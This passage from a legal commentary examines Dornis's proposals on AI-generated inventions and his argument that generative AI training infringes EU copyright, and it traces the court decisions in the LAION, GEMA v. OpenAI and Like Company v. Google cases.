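An invention must also be more than an obvious step. Patent examiners judge this by imagining a person with ordinary skill in the field, who knows all the published work but has no special inventive talent. If ordinary engineers use AI, examiners must assume this person does too, which makes more inventions obvious. Ryan Abbott, the law professor Dornis cites most on this point, thinks everything might eventually be obvious.

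Dornis doubts that examiners could apply such a standard. It assumes that most inventors have similar AI, but he expected a few companies with huge stores of data to have much better systems and keep them secret. Examiners, who have to prove that an invention is obvious, would then not know what ordinary AI can do. If they used the market leader's system as the standard, smaller firms with weaker systems could hardly get a patent. Examiners might instead run an AI on the same problem to see whether it finds the same solution, but he calls this a game of chance because the results vary from run to run.

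Dornis was too pessimistic about access to AI. Anyone can now subscribe to a capable general-purpose model, which makes it easier to say what tools an ordinary engineer has. Varying results are still a problem, and companies still keep secret how they train their systems. Dornis considered data the larger problem and wanted laws requiring companies to share it, because patent reform alone could not keep the AI industry competitive.

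For inventions that AI conceives alone, Dornis proposes a second-tier right modelled on the "petty patents" of Germany, Japan and other countries. The patent office would register it without checking whether the invention is new or obvious. An owner who sued would have to prove in court that the invention was new and not obvious. He thinks courts could manage this because fewer than 2 percent of US patents have been litigated. The right would last ten years at most, and it might not apply against someone who made the same invention independently. As with copyright, it would go to whoever controls the use of the AI, such as a drug company that rents a system to search for new substances.

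Dornis also uses the drug company to answer the objection that developers would be paid twice. If anyone may copy the substances, the company will pay little for the system that finds them. But the shorter right suits medicines badly. Dornis justifies it by saying that AI makes each invention cheaper, but he also says that drug makers need patents because development and regulatory approval after the invention cost so much. AI that finds the molecule does not make those later steps cheaper. He recognizes that one term may not suit everything and suggests different periods for, say, an antenna and a vaccine.

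Another objection is that patent law does not need such a rescue. Burk (2021), in *AI Patents and the Self-Assembling Machine*, calls predictions of the "end of innovation as we know it" hyperbole and considers the patent system flexible enough for AI. This criticism applies more to Dornis's subtitle than to his proposals, since he ends the article by asking for the system to be maintained and says that nobody should shake its foundations.

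### What courts and patent offices have done

Thaler has tested the human requirement in many countries. He filed patent applications naming another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor. The American and European patent offices had already refused them when Dornis wrote, and the American courts upheld the American refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal*. Thaler also tried to register a picture in the United States with a machine as its author, and a federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025.

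Patent authorities have kept to this line. The US patent office's 2025 guidance treats AI as a sophisticated laboratory tool, according to Sterne Kessler's *AI Is Inventing Molecules*. The law firm warns that some patents on AI-assisted inventions may be invalid from the day they are granted, and wants owners to be able to apply without naming an inventor. It has clients who would benefit, but its worry is similar to Dornis's about the toothbrush. Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled on DABUS in 2025. *The Invented Inventor*, a philosophical paper on that ruling and others like it, says courts still require intellectual creation by a natural person while the human share in AI-assisted discovery becomes more nominal.

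## The 2024 study on AI training and copyright, and its reception

Dornis asked in 2020 who should own what an AI produces, and in 2024 he turned to the works used to train AI. That spring the Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of 45 organizations representing about 140,000 authors and performers, commissioned a study from him and Sebastian Stober, a professor of artificial intelligence in Magdeburg. Stober wrote the chapter on the technology and Dornis the chapters on the law. In *Urheberrecht und Training generativer KI-Modelle* (2024), Dornis and Stober name their client on the opening pages and state that the views are theirs alone. Professors in Germany often write such opinions for a client, and anyone can check the reasoning, but the alliance would probably not have publicized a study that reached the opposite conclusion.

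The two presented the study in the European Parliament on 5 September 2024, hosted by Axel Voss, who had steered the EU's 2019 copyright directive through the Parliament. The directive's text and data mining (TDM) exception lets people copy works for automated analysis under set conditions, and most AI companies in Europe rely on it. Voss welcomed the study's finding that the exception does not cover the training of generative AI. In *Studie deckt auf* (2024), a press release by the alliance Initiative Urheberrecht, a lawyer for the German journalists' union speaks of large-scale theft. Dornis said that training infringes copyright and that he sees no valid exception in German or European law.

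### From a web page to a model

An AI company's program might download a web page containing a songwriter's lyrics, strip out the menus and advertisements, and store the lyrics in a collection with billions of other texts. These early steps already make several copies. In EU law, the reproduction right, which is the copyright holder's exclusive right to allow or forbid copying, covers temporary and indirect copies in any form, so the steps need either permission or an exception.

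A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program gives the network part of a text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual word more likely. If a song's lyrics appear often enough in the training data, the model may become able to reproduce them word for word. Memorization means that the model holds training works in a way that lets people recover them in whole or in part. Stober found that current language and image models memorize some of their training data, although nobody built them with a mechanism for storing it.

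Dornis concludes that training makes a further copy "inside" the model. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, takes the opposing view that training encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression, though he would welcome more evidence on the technical steps. Dornis's answer is that copyright has never required a copy that people can perceive directly. A song on a hard disk, for example, cannot be read directly either. This argument seems right for lyrics that the model can reproduce. It is much weaker for a song that appeared once in training and that the model cannot reproduce, which is probably the case for most works in a large training set.

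So memorization alone cannot support the claim that training as such is unlawful. To support that claim, Dornis must rely on the earlier copies in the collection and show that no exception covers them.

One copyright exception that might permit AI training covers temporary copies, such as the copy a browser makes while displaying a page. To qualify, a copy must be transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process, serve a lawful use and have no economic significance of its own. Dornis and Stober conclude that the copies companies make when they collect, prepare and store training data do not qualify. The serious dispute is about the exception for text and data mining (TDM).

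### Is training text and data mining?

The 2019 directive has two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), which it defines as any automated technique "aimed at analysing text and data in digital form in order to generate information", including patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 is for scientific research. Article 4 is open to everyone, including companies, provided they have lawful access to the works and the owners have not reserved their rights (known as opting out).

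The prevailing view among German scholars is that training fits this definition. Malte Stieper, a copyright scholar in Halle, set it out in a 2025 legal opinion. Dornis disagrees, starting from the principle that copyright protects the form of a work and not the information in it. Someone who scans fifty years of song lyrics to find out whether they have become sadder extracts only information. A model that trains on the same lyrics also extracts their word choice, word order and rhymes. Dornis calls the first kind of content semantic and the second syntactic, and he thinks the exception was meant to cover only semantic content.

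He supports this with a technical argument that training does not separate meaning from form. It extracts far more from each work than an ordinary analysis would, and the form ends up in the model's "vector space", a kind of numerical map on which the network places words or images according to how they relate to each other. He quotes a phrase that describes training as copying "expression for expression's sake".

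The distinction is appealing, but it has little basis in the wording of the directive. The training program extracts patterns and correlations, and the definition doesn't restrict these to patterns in meaning. Scholars have long worked out who wrote anonymous texts by counting small words and measuring sentence lengths. They analyse only form, yet it would be strange to deny that this is text mining. A generative model differs in that it can then write more texts of the same kind, but that is a difference in how people use the result, which is not part of the definition.

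Dornis also calls the directive a relic of the "AI stone age", because its drafters did not foresee systems that produce creative work or the disruption they would cause. He thinks nobody should stretch an exception to cover a technology its drafters had not considered. They probably hadn't thought about it much, but the technology was already publicly known. Christie's had sold *Edmond de Belamy*, the AI portrait Dornis himself wrote about in 2020, some six months before the EU adopted the directive.

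The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a bigger difficulty for Dornis's view that Article 4 doesn't cover training. The Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under Article 4. Dornis replies that legislators never dealt with the technology or with how training differs from text and data mining, and so expressed no specific intention. He may be right about what they understood, but the requirement makes much more sense if the exception applies to training.

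### The three-step test and the opt-out

His argument about competition is stronger. International and European copyright law subject every exception to a three-step test: it must be limited to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. Dornis and Stober say that even if training were text and data mining, it would fail the second step, because companies use the protected form of works to build systems that compete with those works. For example, a program that writes birthday songs on request may well take work from a songwriter, while a scholar who counts small words in old letters takes no readers away from anyone.

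Dornis has several objections to the usual answer, which is that the songwriter can opt out. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids countries from making protection depend on formalities, and he considers the opt-out to be one. He also points to practical obstacles. The songwriter can, for instance, put a notice on her own website but not on every page where fans have posted her lyrics. He does not expect private arrangements between copyright owners and AI companies to make up for these shortcomings.

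The directive's rules applied only from 7 June 2021, and Dornis finds no exception that covers training before that date. A company that copied works in Germany in 2020 to train a generative model would therefore be liable even if he is wrong about text and data mining. Few people have built on this argument, perhaps because models from that period are now of little commercial interest.

### Models trained in other countries

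Companies train many of the biggest AI models in the United States. Copyright law is territorial, so German law does not govern copying in a data centre in California. According to Dornis and Stober, everyone who had previously written on the question accepted that rights holders in Europe could do nothing about training abroad.

Dornis avoids this problem by relying on the copy inside the model. If the model contains the songwriter's lyrics, a company that offers it to users in Germany is making those lyrics available to the public there. Making them available is a separate act, covered by its own exclusive right. German law applies to it, and German courts can hear the case, because the company directs its service at people in Germany.

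The argument resembles his work on trademarks, but the reasoning is more conventional. He wanted courts in trademark cases to stop requiring an act within the protecting country, whereas in the 2024 study he accepts that copyright is territorial and finds an act in Germany that others had overlooked.

The drawback is that a claim by this route depends on memorization. A songwriter whose lyrics were used to train an American model has no such claim if they cannot be recovered from it, however many copies the company made while building it. The AI Act may help her a little, since it requires providers to comply with European copyright law, and Dornis thinks private parties could sue over breaches in some circumstances.

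The study's last chapter moves from law to policy. In 2020, before ChatGPT appeared, Dornis saw no great urgency in the threat to artists, but he had since changed his mind. He now expects AI output to displace a good deal of human work in journalism, entertainment and everyday products, says that legislators cannot wait and see, and asks for fair competition and compensation.

### The later articles

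The study is in German, and in 2025 Dornis presented its argument to readers elsewhere in two articles. *The Training of Generative AI Is Not Text and Data Mining*, in the *European Intellectual Property Review*, addresses whether training counts as text and data mining (TDM). The second article, in the Munich journal *IIC*, is about reproductions inside the model and making them available to the public. Widla cites it in *Między prawem publicznym a prawem prywatnym*, a Polish article on copyright and the AI Act, in a footnote that also lists a paper by E. Alonso and Nicola Lucchi. Dornis holds a minority view, but Alonso and Lucchi also question whether the TDM exception supports generative training.

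Dornis and Stober wrote *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* for researchers who work with music data, and first posted it in early 2025. It also covers the documentation of training sources and the position in the United States, where companies rely on fair use, a general defence under which judges weigh factors including the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market for the original. Dornis and Stober argue that memorization causes copyright problems whether or not fair use or an exception for text and data mining (TDM) covers the training itself. By July 2025, two lower US courts had accepted fair use for AI training, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), which described the European question as still open.

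### LAION: a dataset in Hamburg

The first German judgment came three weeks after the presentation in Brussels. Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, had sued LAION, a non-profit association that built a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The dataset contains only links to the images, but to build it LAION had downloaded them, including one of Kneschke's, so that software could check whether each description matched its image.

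The Hamburg Regional Court held that the download was a reproduction and that the exception for temporary copies did not cover it. Both holdings are consistent with Dornis's position. But the court dismissed the claim because it considered the download to be text and data mining for scientific research under Article 3, even though companies could also use the dataset later. It did not have to decide on Article 4.

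In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal and went further, holding that Article 4 covered the download too. The picture agency's website had prohibited automated programs in ordinary prose, and the judges did not accept this as an opt-out that machines could read at the time of the download in 2021.

The case then went to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil matters. dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) announced a hearing for 3 September 2026. The ruling is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

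These judgments concerned the preparation of a dataset, though LAION's supporters and opponents have both drawn broad conclusions from them. Checking whether a caption fits a picture is analysis even by Dornis's narrow definition, so he could accept the Hamburg result and keep his view of training.

### GEMA v. OpenAI: song lyrics in Munich

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, in its lawsuit against OpenAI. GEMA had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests.

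The court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics and that this was reproduction. The lyrics existed in the models only as probability values, but the court considered this enough because the law covers copies in any form, as Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* reports. The models' answers to users were further infringements, and the court held OpenAI responsible for them, not the users. The TDM exception did not cover the copies in the models, because it permits copying for analysis and a lasting copy goes beyond that.

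This finding closely matches what Dornis had written about copies inside the model, and it is the best support he has had from a court. But the judges disagreed with his main thesis. They accepted that the exception applies to language models in principle and covers the copies a company needs to assemble its training data. Under this reading, OpenAI may train on lyrics as long as the model does not retain them, whereas Dornis holds that infringement begins with the first download.

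The choice of songs also favoured GEMA, because famous lyrics appear on many websites and so recur in a model's training data. The ruling offers little to a songwriter whose work appeared on only one web page.

Legal scholars have disputed the reasoning. Okoń asks whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as a reproduction in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*. The judgment was open to appeal when the court delivered it, and a regional court's view does not bind other courts.

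### Like Company v. Google: the Advocate General's opinion

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the directive means. Its first case on generative AI involves Like Company, a Hungarian publisher whose website about Lake Balaton reported in 2023 that a singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium there. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, when a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary, it described a special pool, with exact measurements, that the article had not mentioned. Like Company sued in Budapest, and in April 2025 the Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

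Dornis saw an opportunity in the case. In August 2025, he and Lucchi published a long analysis, *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, which argues that training may involve reproduction and that offering the output through a public interface may count as communicating works to the public. The Initiative Urheberrecht recommended it to readers as summer reading in *Generative KI und der Anwendungsbereich des EU-Urheberrechts* (2025). Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, by contrast, urged the judges to be cautious in their *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026).

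Like Company's case is an awkward one for deciding the law of AI training. The company relies on a separate right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers rather than on copyright in its articles. That right covers only the online use of press publications.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General advises the court before it decides, and the judges often follow the advice but don't have to. Szpunar recommends that they refuse to answer the training questions. He considers them hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on these articles and, in any case, training is not an online use of a press publication.

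In Szpunar (2026), *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, the Advocate General discusses the training questions for the sake of completeness. He agrees with Dornis, contrary to Bonadio, that using works to train a language model involves acts of reproduction. But he rejects the central claim of the 2024 study, and with it nearly all of Dornis's argument on Article 4. He interprets the TDM exception by its text, context and purpose, as Dornis does, and concludes that as a rule it permits training. He also finds that training passes the three-step test because it is a special case, does not conflict with normal exploitation of the works and does not unreasonably prejudice their owners.

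KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that, under Szpunar's version of the exception, companies may not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, and owners can still opt out. He also warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

Szpunar is more favourable to publishers on the chatbot's answers. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), an answer can infringe if it recognizably reuses an article's form of expression to the point where the reader no longer needs the original. Repeating only the facts does not infringe. Dornis also distinguishes form from information, but he applies the distinction to the machine's input, while Szpunar applies it to the output. Szpunar's version is easier for a court to use because judges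 can compare an answer with an article. Under his version, a publisher has no claim if the chatbot learns from its articles and then writes something different.

The judges were still deliberating in late November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. If they follow Szpunar on admissibility, they will decide the case without ruling on training, leaving Dornis's question to a later case.
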